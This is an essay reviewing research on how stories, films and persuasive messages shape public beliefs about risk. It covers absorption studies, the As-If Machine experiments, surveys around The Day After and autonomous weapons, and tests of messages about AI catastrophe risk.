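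Most of the experiments used "Murder at the Mall", a true account in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. In the first experiment, 97 students read it and then answered questions, including how often people in the United States are stabbed to death and how likely such a death was at a mall in Ohio. The more absorbed half gave higher estimates, by about one point on the two eight-option questions combined. The difference is modest, but one murder is almost no evidence of how common murders are, so even a small shift is unwarranted. Across the first three experiments, the more absorbed readers also wanted tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, which one killing cannot justify either.

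Green and Brock tested whether people who already thought the world was violent found the story more gripping. They asked 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before the students read it, and those beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became. In the second experiment, with 69 students, they tried to control absorption by telling some readers to imagine themselves as the victim's sister and others to look for words too difficult for a fourth grader. The instructions made little difference, and several of the students who were supposed to look for difficult words said they had become caught up in the story and forgotten to. The best evidence in the article that absorption changes readers' beliefs comes from the fourth experiment, with 258 people and a different story. In that experiment, instructions did reduce absorption, and readers' beliefs then matched the story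 less closely.

In the second experiment, the students also went back over the story and circled anything that seemed false or made no sense. The more absorbed readers circled about four passages on average, and the others circled between ten and eleven. Green and Brock's explanation is that absorbed readers are less inclined to doubt, but it could also be that readers who notice something false stop being absorbed. A study of 152 students, *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, found that readers who were more absorbed in a story also thought it more realistic, which fits both explanations.

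Green and Brock told some students that a story about a murder came from a newspaper and others that it came from a fiction magazine. Overall, this made little difference to how absorbed the students were or what they believed afterwards. Many didn't remember which they had been told, and in the first experiment 32 of 95 gave the wrong answer or said they didn't know. Among those who remembered correctly, a few differences appeared, but they went in opposite directions in the two experiments.

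Whether the makers of a story offer it as a forecast matters a great deal to a critic, but many readers may soon forget whether they did. That could help a film as much as it helps *AI 2027*. We can infer only so much from a story about a stabbing in a shopping centre, though, because such a stabbing is believable as news or as fiction, and the robot assassins of *The Terminator* are not.

Openly fictional material can affect people's estimates of real dangers. Kitzmann and Mistele describe a 2010 experiment in which Karyn Riddle assigned students to watch television programmes that varied in how often and how vividly they showed violence. Students shown the most frequent and vivid violence gave higher estimates of crime and police misconduct. Green and Appel (2024) reviewed research on transportation, or absorption in a story, and say that stories change people "at least temporarily". An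 experiment that ends after one session cannot show whether the change lasts.

### Psychological closeness, and doubts about vividness

The third explanation starts from the idea that some events feel distant to people. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say an event can be distant in time, place or likelihood, or because it would happen to people unlike oneself. Distant events stay abstract, and making an event more concrete should bring it closer. For most people an AI catastrophe is remote in nearly all these ways, since it has no date or particular location and nobody has been through one.

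During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers tried to make the risk feel closer by having people imagine being affected. *Risks real and imagined* (2021), a commentary in Nature Aging, describes a guided exercise in which older adults imagined a scenario of infection, and reports that it had wide-reaching effects on how they dealt with their own risk. In related work, Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues paired imagined consequences with facts about the virus. If the exercise frightened someone too much, health officials could correct the impression with figures on infections and deaths, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI catastrophe.

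Vividness probably does little by itself. *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, a 1982 article by Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson, reviewed the laboratory studies. Most of them compared concrete with abstract wording, or the same message with and without pictures or video. The vivid version usually had no more effect on people's judgements than the dull one. The main exception was the case history of one person, which often influenced people more than statistics did.

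Taylor and Thompson also pointed out a weakness in these experiments. Participants have to read even the dull version, but outside the laboratory people choose what to read. If *AI 2027* reaches many people who would never open a technical report, its vividness has mattered a great deal, even if people paid to read both would find them equally convincing.

More recent research on closeness is also mixed. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. One, from 2024, covers messages that present a risk as near or far in time, and the other, from 2026, covers psychological distance from climate change. They conclude that experiments which try to make an issue feel closer have had inconsistent effects on attitudes and behaviour. One possible reason is that most such messages are the same for everybody, and a story about a flooded house may have little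 effect on a reader who lives on a hill.

### The As-If Machine experiments

Ashkinaze and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a program that helps people write stories about how an event would affect their own lives. A participant first answers questions about their circumstances. The program then writes an opening in which the event begins to affect them, predicts what would happen next and turns the predictions into a plot. The participant continues the story, and whenever they pause, a language model suggests a few words that they can accept or ignore. Early testers objected when the program told them what they felt, so the team stopped it from doing so. In the finished stories, the program mostly supplied physical details such as streets and kitchens, while the participants wrote about worry and panic.

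The first experiment, in April 2026, was about cuts to science funding. Of 1,007 adults, 333 spent about six minutes using a writing program to write a story about a day when they learn that the next appointment with a medical specialist is 14 months away, because the government cut grants that train specialists. Another 331 read an expert's story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. The other 343 used the program to write an unrelated story, about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours. The second experiment, in August, divided 894 people among the same three tasks, but its topic was a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts payments, navigation and phones. The expert's story came from a NATO workshop.

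Afterwards, participants answered questions about how close the issue felt and what policies they supported. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher the people who had written about the issue scored than the other two groups. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary. By convention, psychologists call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

| Topic | Compared with | Psychological closeness | Policy attitudes |
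|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Writing about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.10 (may be chance) |
| Satellite cybersecurity | Reading an expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite cybersecurity | Writing about something unrelated | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Closeness rose by almost the same amount in both experiments, but policy attitudes changed substantially only in the satellite experiment. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had written about a satellite attack rated their intention to vote against a candidate who cut satellite security at 72, compared with 62 for those who read the NATO story and 58 for those who wrote about something else. In the science experiment, people who had written about the long wait wanted 19% of federal spending to go to the National Institutes of Health, and the other two groups wanted 17%.

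Ashkinaze and colleagues think the difference arose because people already had settled opinions about science funding. Over two years, 493 American national news stories mentioned science funding, while only 17 mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. Political ideology also explained more of the variation in people's views on science funding than on satellite cybersecurity. In the science experiment, writing increased support among people who said they knew little about the issue and had almost no effect on the rest.

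This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary how settled people's opinions were, and they changed the questions between the experiments. The science experiment had only two questions about attitudes. One asked how much people had personally benefited from American science over the past decade, and a story about a future appointment is unlikely to change that answer. The satellite experiment had seven, all about how important the issue was or what to do about it. The change in questions may explain some of the difference in results. The researchers checked several other possible causes, including changes to the program, and found little support for them.

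Neither topic was an AI catastrophe, and it is hard to say which one an AI catastrophe resembles more. As with satellites, few people have thought through how AI could affect them in a crisis. But AI is in the news every day, and a president who calls the warnings a hoax has probably already settled some people's opinions. The scenarios also differ because a participant can describe getting through a day when card payments fail, but nobody would be alive to get through the day after extinction.

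When the team combined the two experiments, closeness accounted for most of the attitude change they could trace, and absorption in the story added little. That does not refute Green and Brock, who studied readers rather than people writing a story under time pressure. The researchers measured closeness and attitudes at the same time, so they cannot be sure that one caused the other. They also asked their questions right after the writing, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted.

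### Closeness without a change in likelihood

None of the questions about closeness or policy measured how likely participants thought a satellite attack or a 14-month wait was. A separate question about realism covered only whether events would unfold as in the story if the scenario happened. Participants could therefore have felt closer to the danger and supported more spending without changing their minds about whether the scenario would occur.

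That would be reasonable. Many participants said the exercise had shown them how much they depended on satellites, for instance because they carried no cash and paid for everything by card or phone. Someone who learns that an attack would do more damage than they had thought has good reason to support protection against it, even if an attack seems no likelier than before. A story can teach people about consequences this way if its details are accurate.

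Making the harm feel close is less useful for an AI catastrophe, because hardly anyone needs a story to learn that extinction would be bad. Sceptics mostly dispute that it will happen, and feeling close to the danger gives them no reason to change their minds. If they do raise their estimate of the risk after reading a story, Carroll's experiments suggest that they may have done so just because the catastrophe was easy to picture. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use a program like theirs to make an invented danger feel personal. The program would presumably work the same way whether or not the danger was real.

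### Details that convince some people and put off others

In the science experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common theme both in comments about what had worked and in comments about what had not. Some participants found it made the harm easy to imagine. Others thought no patient would wait that long, especially with a serious illness, or accepted the wait but did not believe funding cuts had caused it. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between specificity and credibility, since a precise claim is easier to picture but also easier to reject.

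Implausibility was the most common complaint in the satellite experiment, making up 29 of 78 substantive criticisms. People objected more to the scale of the event than to any single detail, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet attitudes changed most in this experiment. Implausibility may therefore put off some readers without cancelling the effect on the rest, though we cannot tell from an average over 298 people whether those who complained were less persuaded.

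Personal details had a further drawback. Some participants in the science experiment said they had become so involved in their own medical problem that they lost sight of funding as a policy issue. A few in the satellite experiment said the story described the disruption but did not explain how an attack had caused it or how better security could have prevented it. A story about one family after an AI catastrophe could also move readers without giving them any idea what a government should have done.

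*The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) reports seven main experiments and six supplementary ones in which information about the causes of an outcome regularly made people think it less likely. Other studies have found the opposite, and people can also commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed chain of events more likely than one of the events it contains. A forecaster who adds a step to a scenario therefore cannot assume that readers will find the ending easier to believe.

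The details that worked best in the satellite experiment were those people could check against their own lives, such as how they pay for groceries. The 14-month wait was harder to check because most participants knew only part of the health system it described. Readers can check almost none of the details in *AI 2027* against their own lives. They have no experience of 200,000 copies of an AI programmer or a committee that votes 6–4 on whether to keep using one, so they have to decide whether to trust the writers.

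## What films about nuclear war and killer robots did to their viewers' opinions

Ashkinaze and colleagues gave each participant a story about their own life and asked for opinions straight afterwards. A film gives millions of people the same story, and researchers often have no record of what those people thought beforehand. *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that the American network ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983, is an exception, because several groups of researchers questioned people before and after it. Its viewers were in much the same position as people who watch a film about an AI catastrophe, because none of them had lived through a war between nuclear powers and they disagreed about how to prevent one.

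### The audience for *The Day After*

The film is set around Kansas City and the university town of Lawrence, Kansas, an area with real missile silos. It follows a doctor, a farming family preparing for a wedding, and airmen from a missile base. Many of the characters die when the missiles land or later from radiation sickness. The film never makes clear which country fired first.

*‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience for *The Day After* at about 100 million. The broadcast reached 46% of homes with a television, and 62% of homes where somebody was watching television at the time. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts the audience at more than 80 million, which would still be about a third of the population.

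Campaigners for a nuclear "freeze", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop adding to their nuclear weapons, saw the film as a chance to recruit. They got advance copies, organised viewing parties and coached local members for interviews. In a master's thesis, Powell quotes the director, Nicholas Meyer, as hoping to reach people who had not yet formed an opinion. Supporters of deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, feared he would. William Rusher, the publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987) report in *War of the Worlds Revisited* that the American Psychiatric Association warned of psychological side effects and that the Federal Emergency Management Agency added staff in case they occurred.

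### What changed after the broadcast

Crossen and colleagues ran nationwide telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. They concluded that it had not transformed people's views on weapons or nuclear war. Because the surveys took place in one evening, other news had almost no time to affect the answers, but viewers also had no time to think the film over or argue about it.

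The researchers also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups, and saw no sign of a new movement against nuclear weapons. The one change that surprised them was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, the tendency to support the national leader when the country seems in danger, which helped President Reagan. Meyer had wanted the opposite, and according to Overpeck he told journalists that ABC was spending millions of dollars to call Reagan a liar, because officials in Reagan's administration had claimed that Americans could easily survive a nuclear war.

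Overpeck cites two other polls with similar results. George Washington University found that support for the freeze movement was the same after the film as before. Its poll may not be independent evidence, because William Adams, who worked with Crossen, was at that university. In the other poll, which *Time* reported, more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after watching the film, and more thought nuclear war unlikely.

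For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. They asked about much more than policy, and found substantial changes in how much people thought about nuclear war, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was. People rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower than before, and fewer wanted to survive one. These results are compatible with the polls, which were mostly about government policy, because someone can become more frightened of nuclear war without changing their mind about whether America needs more missiles.

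*The Day After* had an obvious way to affect viewers' feelings, because it gave them particular people to picture, such as a bride who loses her fiancé and slowly dies of radiation sickness. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that Americans thought of nuclear war mostly in the abstract. When asked to describe it, they talked about total ruin and mentioned destroyed buildings more than dead or injured people, while survivors of Hiroshima talked almost entirely about human suffering.

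Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes in people who had not watched the film as in those who had. They thought the controversy around the film was partly responsible, which makes the effect of the film itself hard to isolate. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would understate the influence of the whole event, since the controversy reached both groups. Comparing everyone's answers before and after would include the effect of any other news from those weeks, when the United States was preparing to put new nuclear missiles in West Germany.

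Schofield and Pavelchak described people's reactions as depressive. After the broadcast, people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war, yet they were more likely to say they intended to act against it, especially if they had seen the film. Crossen and colleagues looked at what people did, rather than what they said they intended, and found no surge in activism. Thousands of people telephoned the White House or ABC, according to Overpeck, but the audience was 80 million or more. Six months later, one high school student told the *New York Times* the film had something to do with how he or she would vote. Another said he and his friends had talked about it for a few days and then got bored.

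Daniel and colleagues used questionnaires to measure the mood of 37 volunteers immediately before and after they watched the film. Nineteen of them filled in the questionnaires again 72 hours later. The table shows the average scores for those 19. Higher scores mean a worse mood.

| Measure | Before the film | Just after it | 72 hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (20 statements) | 43.8 | 55.5 | 42.2 |
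| Anxiety (checklist of adjectives) | 10.1 | 12.9 | 7.2 |
| Depression | 15.9 | 20.1 | 14.8 |
| Hostility | 9.3 | 13.2 | 10.5 |

These figures suggest that the distress passed within three days, but the evidence is weak. Daniel and colleagues had no comparison group, and most of their volunteers had answered notices at a Unitarian church or a medical school. Thirteen of the 37 were already active in groups that raised awareness of nuclear war. Eighteen people did not return the last questionnaire, and they may have been the ones who were still upset.

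Daniel and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier experiment in which students watched a film about accidents in a woodworking shop. Men's anxiety rose by about 14 points after the workshop film and by about 11 after *The Day After*. One of their explanations was that workshop accidents seemed more relevant to viewers' everyday lives than nuclear war. That would fit the research on psychological closeness, but only 13 men in their sample provided complete scores, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

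Most of the predicted panic did not happen. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group opposed to nuclear weapons, had cleared their schedules for the next day to help distressed viewers, but Overpeck reports that the telephone hotlines for these viewers were mostly silent. The audience knew it was watching a film, and weeks of publicity had prepared people for it.

### Why opinions on policy were harder to change

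One reason is that most Americans already agreed with the campaigners' main demand, so a film could not convert them to it. Fiske reports that 77% supported a freeze if both countries took part, with little difference by age, gender, income or education. This is only a partial explanation, because Americans were far more divided over other questions, such as the new missiles in Europe, and opinions on those could have moved in either direction.

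A more important reason may be that both sides agreed that nuclear war would be horrible. Reagan's communications director said everyone agreed on this, but that the film left out the more important question of how to prevent such a war. When ABC interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz straight after the film, he said it showed that nuclear war was unacceptable, and that America kept nuclear weapons so that nobody would use them. Reagan later wrote that the film had greatly depressed him, but he too defended his existing policy. Supporters of a nuclear freeze concluded from the same scenes that the weapons themselves were the danger.

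The film did imply one disputed claim, because deterrence fails in the story. The president of the American Security Council, a group that supported deterrence, complained that this was a political statement. But deterrence fails in the film because the scriptwriter chose that outcome, so the film gave no evidence about how likely it was to fail in reality. A viewer who trusted deterrence could accept everything the film showed about the effects of nuclear war and still think the policy would prevent one.

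Overpeck describes two families interviewed about the film on the television programme *The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour*. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called it propaganda that would prepare Americans to disarm. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, thought it would shake people out of their complacency. Neither family could name a scene that supported or contradicted their position. Both thought the film was against deterrence, but they disagreed about whether that was good. Two families are only an illustration, and these two were unlikely to change their minds because both had already demonstrated publicly on the issue.

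*The Day After* also gave viewers no advice about what to do. Its closing caption, according to The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America*, expresses the hope that nations, peoples and leaders will "find the means to avert the fateful day". Powell sees a similar problem in the astronomer Carl Sagan's campaign to warn the public about nuclear winter, which began shortly before the broadcast. Sagan described the danger vividly in a magazine that went to millions of homes, but nearly all his recommendations were things only governments could do. At his conference in Washington, an Indonesian member of parliament told him that all his country could do was pray. Schofield and Pavelchak found that people felt less able to make a difference, which is what one would expect if a warning describes a danger without saying what an ordinary person can do about it.

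*Amerika* (1987), a television series with the opposite politics, had just as little effect on opinion of the United Nations. It imagined the United States under Soviet occupation, with the occupying troops travelling under a United Nations flag. In surveys by Adams, 49% of people thought the United Nations was doing a good job before the series and 50% thought so after it, according to the think tank EPPC (1987), which took the figures from a newspaper column. People probably did not take the fictional troops as information about the real organisation.

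Lowry wrote in the CNN article *How ‘The Day After’ brought Americans together* that the film almost surely helped end the Cold War sooner. The surveys don't support that claim if it means that the film changed the public's views on policy. It could still be true if the film influenced a few decision-makers, because a survey of the general public would not detect that.

### The "killer robot" experiment

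Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making each decision, are a closer parallel to AI catastrophe than nuclear missiles are, and they have appeared in films for decades. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether such language or reminders of science fiction affect people's opinions. They summarised the results on the website Good Authority, partly in reply to a *New York Times* article by Ed Finn arguing that familiar stories make people worry too much about rogue machines.

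Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, varying whether the questions called autonomous weapons "killer robots". They also asked everyone which popular films and television series they had seen from a list that included several featuring killer robots. Half the sample answered this question before giving their opinions on autonomous weapons, so that science fiction would be on their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards.

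Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference to the sample as a whole. Young and Carpenter concluded that the campaigners' language was unlikely to have caused the widespread opposition to these weapons. When they asked people to explain their opinions in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or practical reasons for not wanting machines to decide whom to kill.

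This is good evidence that a single phrase does not frighten people into supporting a ban, but weaker evidence that films have had no effect. Most adults in the survey had probably been familiar with the idea of killer robots for years, so one more reminder could not add much. People also don't always know where their fears come from, and someone who gives a moral reason for opposing killer robots may have first thought about the question because of a film.

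A survey of this size could also have missed a small effect. Between two groups of 500 people answering a yes-or-no question, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to about six percentage points (1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.06). The reminder could therefore have changed the minds of two or three people in a hundred without Young and Carpenter detecting it.

They did find that the biggest science fiction fans, who had seen many of the films, were more likely to oppose the development of autonomous weapons, and that their opposition was stronger if they had answered the questions about films first. The researchers did not control who watched the films, so the greater opposition among fans does not prove that the films caused it. But they assigned the order of the questions, so the effect of asking about films first is better evidence. It suggests that some fans had the films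 in mind when they gave their opinions. However, this effect appeared only in a small part of the sample, where chance differences are more common, so another survey would need to replicate it before anyone relied on it.

### Dystopian stories and a friendly robot

In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, political scientists Jones and Paris (2018) ran three experiments on dystopian fiction, meaning stories like *The Hunger Games* that depict an oppressive or ruined future society. They found that such stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. They found no evidence for the common assumption that these stories also make audiences trust government less and feel powerless.

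That seems to conflict with Schofield and Pavelchak's finding that Americans felt less able to make a difference after *The Day After*. The two kinds of story may have different effects, since the heroes of many dystopian stories fight back against a cruel government and achieve something, while the characters in *The Day After* can do nothing about the missiles. The researchers also asked about different things, as confidence that one can help prevent a nuclear war is narrower than a general sense of political influence.

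If Jones and Paris are right, a political film may change an opinion that its makers did not intend to change. For example, a director might make a film about a company that loses control of its AI, hoping to persuade viewers to support regulation. If the film resembles a dystopian adventure in which rebels attack the company's buildings, some viewers might come to see sabotage more favourably without changing their opinion of regulation. Nobody can predict this effect from the experiments on dystopian fiction alone, but a researcher who asked viewers only about regulation would miss it.

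Films can also make a new technology more attractive. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films from 2012. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who befriends the robot that looks after him. The comparison film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about journalists who interview a man who says he can travel in time. The students who saw *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what humanlike robots are. Students with a clearer idea also tended to feel more connected to the robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to buy or use one. The researchers found the same pattern two weeks later.

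The students did not choose which film to watch, so the difference in how clearly they understood robots is probably due to the film. The other links are only correlations. Students who already liked robots might have felt more connected to them and been more willing to buy one whichever film they saw. The two-week follow-up is a strength, but the sample was small, mostly female and on average 21 years old.

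*Robot and Frank* is set in the near future, and its robot resembles machines that companies are already developing. A more fantastical film might influence viewers less. Appel and colleagues describe experiments by David Rapp and others, who put the same information into fantastical and ordinary stories. Readers used some information from both to answer questions about the real world, but they used less from the fantastical ones. People may find it easier to separate a story from what they know about the world when its setting is strange. A film about a superintelligence that builds swarms of tiny machines may therefore change fewer beliefs than one about a failure at a local bank.

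Young and Carpenter studied attitudes to one type of weapon, and Appel and colleagues studied attitudes to one type of household robot. Neither studied a film about human extinction. Heavy viewers of science fiction were more worried about autonomous weapons, while people who had watched a film about a kind robot were, indirectly, more open to buying one. The effect of science fiction on people's fear of AI therefore probably depends on what the AI in the story does.

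### Who chooses to watch

Outside experiments, people choose which films they watch, and they tend to choose subjects that already interest them. This self-selection can produce a strong correlation between watching a film and being afraid, even if the film changed nobody's mind.

Suppose that 20% of a population already worries about AI, and that half of the worried people see a film about an AI catastrophe but only 10% of the others do. The audience then includes 10% of the population who were worried and 8% who were not. This means 56% of viewers are worried, compared with 12% of non-viewers. A survey after the film would find that viewers were more than four times as likely as non-viewers to worry about AI, although the film had changed nobody's opinion.

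Several surveys, however, have found that people who watch a lot of science fiction are more favourable towards AI and some other new technologies than people who don't. Stories may make inventions seem exciting, or people who like technology may also like stories about it. Young people and men are more likely to be enthusiastic about some futuristic technologies, and if they also watch more science fiction, their enthusiasm could look like an effect of the films.

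Researchers can reduce the problem by adjusting for age, gender and politics, but they can adjust only for characteristics they measured. Fiske points out a similar difficulty in research on anxiety about nuclear war. Anxious people had lower self-esteem and felt less supported by others. Fear of nuclear war might have made them feel vulnerable, or people who felt vulnerable for other reasons might have found nuclear war especially frightening.

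Self-selection was a smaller problem with *The Day After*, because so many Americans watched it that its viewers can't have been a small group of enthusiasts. Schofield and Pavelchak also knew what people had thought two weeks earlier, so they could look for changes instead of only comparing opinions afterwards. With *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary about the risks and benefits of AI, people have to decide to see it. If a researcher found that most people leaving the cinema were worried about AI, they might already have been worried when they bought their tickets.

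A better study would randomly assign people to watch either a film about an AI catastrophe or something unrelated, then question both groups that day and again some weeks later. Appel and colleagues did this with their 56 students and the robot film, though a study of opinions on regulation would need a much larger sample. Even this design would measure the film's effect on people who were asked to watch it, rather than on those who would choose to. Committed sceptics, for example, might come out more convinced that the danger is fiction, but few of them would be in the film's real audience.

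## Stories, arguments and present harms in tests of messages about AI

Someone who wants the public to take AI catastrophe seriously can tell a story about one, explain the reasoning without a story, or talk about harm that AI is already doing. Since 2023 academics, campaigners and pollsters have tested all three approaches on volunteers, mostly with texts that take a few minutes to read. Several of the testers had a stake in the result. Some testers measured whether a message changed people's beliefs, while others asked people which of several messages would make them act.

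### One victim or a statistic

The best evidence for stories comes from an honours student and her colleagues, who shared their results with a community already worried about AI. They recruited 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Using ChatGPT for the first drafts, they wrote short texts about risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons designed with AI. Each text had one version about a single victim and another that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one text.

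All the texts raised concern, and those about a single victim raised it more. Participants rated the victim stories as more vivid, and in the team's statistical analysis vividness accounted for the difference. This matches what Taylor and Thompson found about case histories of one person. The vividness explanation is less certain than the result, since people may call a text vivid because it alarmed them.

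The most compelling text was a hypothetical story about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It did better than the other victim stories, which came from news reports. However, the harms also differed in kind. A nerve agent, unlike a deepfake, is a deadly poison, and people already know that such poisons exist. To test whether being hypothetical made any difference, researchers would have to tell one group that the poisoning had happened and another that it might happen.

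The story is also very different from an AI catastrophe, which would have billions of victims. The team acknowledged that extinction is hard to present through one person, but still advised people who want to raise concern to make the danger vivid. They took no position on whether raising concern is good, and suggested that the television series *Chernobyl* may have made people too afraid of nuclear power. One reader replied that raising concern is a poor goal unless people also come to understand something true.

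### Arguments without a story

AI Impacts, a research group, tested plain arguments on about 570 Americans over four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Its researchers had written up the main arguments for AI risk and wanted to know whether the ones they found weakest would also fail with the public. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave a new estimate. One of the eleven was a dummy that argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

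In the main round, 65% of people gave the same estimate twice, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3%. This is weak evidence that the arguments had any effect. If the roughly 175 people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to go up or down, a gap at least as wide as 100 against 75 would still appear about one time in seventeen (25 ÷ √175 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations).

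The dummy argument was among the three that people found most compelling, but also among the three that raised their estimates least. One participant rated an argument four out of five but cut their estimate from 26% to zero. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that a message changed anyone's mind, which is a reason for caution about the nerve agent story too.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human failings getting out of hand, such as misusing powerful tools or moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a rival species came next. An appeal to expert opinion did worst, but its readers learned that experts put the risk at around 5%, and the average participant had started at 24%, so lowering the estimate was a sensible response. The exact order doesn't mean much, since only about 45 people read each argument.

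In the first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. The group removed the counterarguments for the main round. Stories about catastrophe rarely include objections, which may make them more persuasive until someone argues back.

People may accept that AI is dangerous and still care more about other problems, so a better argument for the danger would not necessarily change their minds. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems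 mattered more, particularly climate change.

### Longer warnings

People who spent longer with the subject changed their opinions more, though the studies of them had no comparison groups. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied whether describing AI in human terms, such as by writing that a program "thinks", affects readers' opinions. To check that a text could change opinions in one sitting at all, they gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. They kept the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test.

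These readers rated AI's effect on society less favourably afterwards and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 for the question about society and about 37 for the one about safety testing. The result was inconclusive for the question about humans losing control of AI, the subject closest to AI catastrophe.

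The finding about society is more reliable than the one about safety testing, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, which could explain some of the change. They also compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, rather than with the 718 participants who read neutral descriptions of AI. Among those 718, human-like language made almost no difference, and the label "killer robots" made none in the survey on autonomous weapons, so the content of a text seems to matter more than its wording.

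Wilson, who wants to spread accessible explanations of AI risk, got a larger response from a much shorter text, a three-minute article on superintelligence. It used the researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of a child who inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it. After reading it, 52% of people were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The analogy is partly a story, with a character and a predicament, but every detail stands for a step in the argument. The percentages alone don't show how many people would have answered the same way after any serious article about AI. *Paper Summary*, which tested news articles and videos about AI and human extinction on American and Dutch audiences, also gave everyone the same treatment.

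The longest warning was an evening event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that contains the story of Sable. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares (2026) reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares was measuring his own persuasiveness.

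About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The table groups them by how much they said they had known about the subject and omits one person who had heard nothing.

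| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern makes sense, since a newcomer has more to learn from an hour's discussion, and the fall among experts comes from two people. But participants rated their familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard striking new arguments might have decided that they had known little beforehand, which would produce some of the same pattern.

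The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, half of them put the risk at around 50% or more, while the median AI researcher who answered a similar question in 2023 said 5%. That question did not include the assumption about unimpeded companies, which probably explains some of the gap. Some of it also comes from who attended, since these were people willing to spend an evening on a book with that title. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll. And the event mixed a talk, an interview and a discussion, so nobody can say which part changed people's minds.

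### Extinction against jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that messages about extinction do worse than messages about everyday harms, which is the result campaigners are most likely to act on. The team work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risks; the campaign agency Blue State; and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the European think tank that had published its own AI scenarios. They all favour stronger rules, including rules against catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail. But Seismic had already concluded from surveys in five countries that jobs and relationships were promising subjects, and the team presented the new test as validating those findings.

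On 20 and 21 October 2025 the team tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In a method called maximum difference scaling, respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person did this 15 times with different sets. A message that people pick equally often as most and least likely scores about zero.

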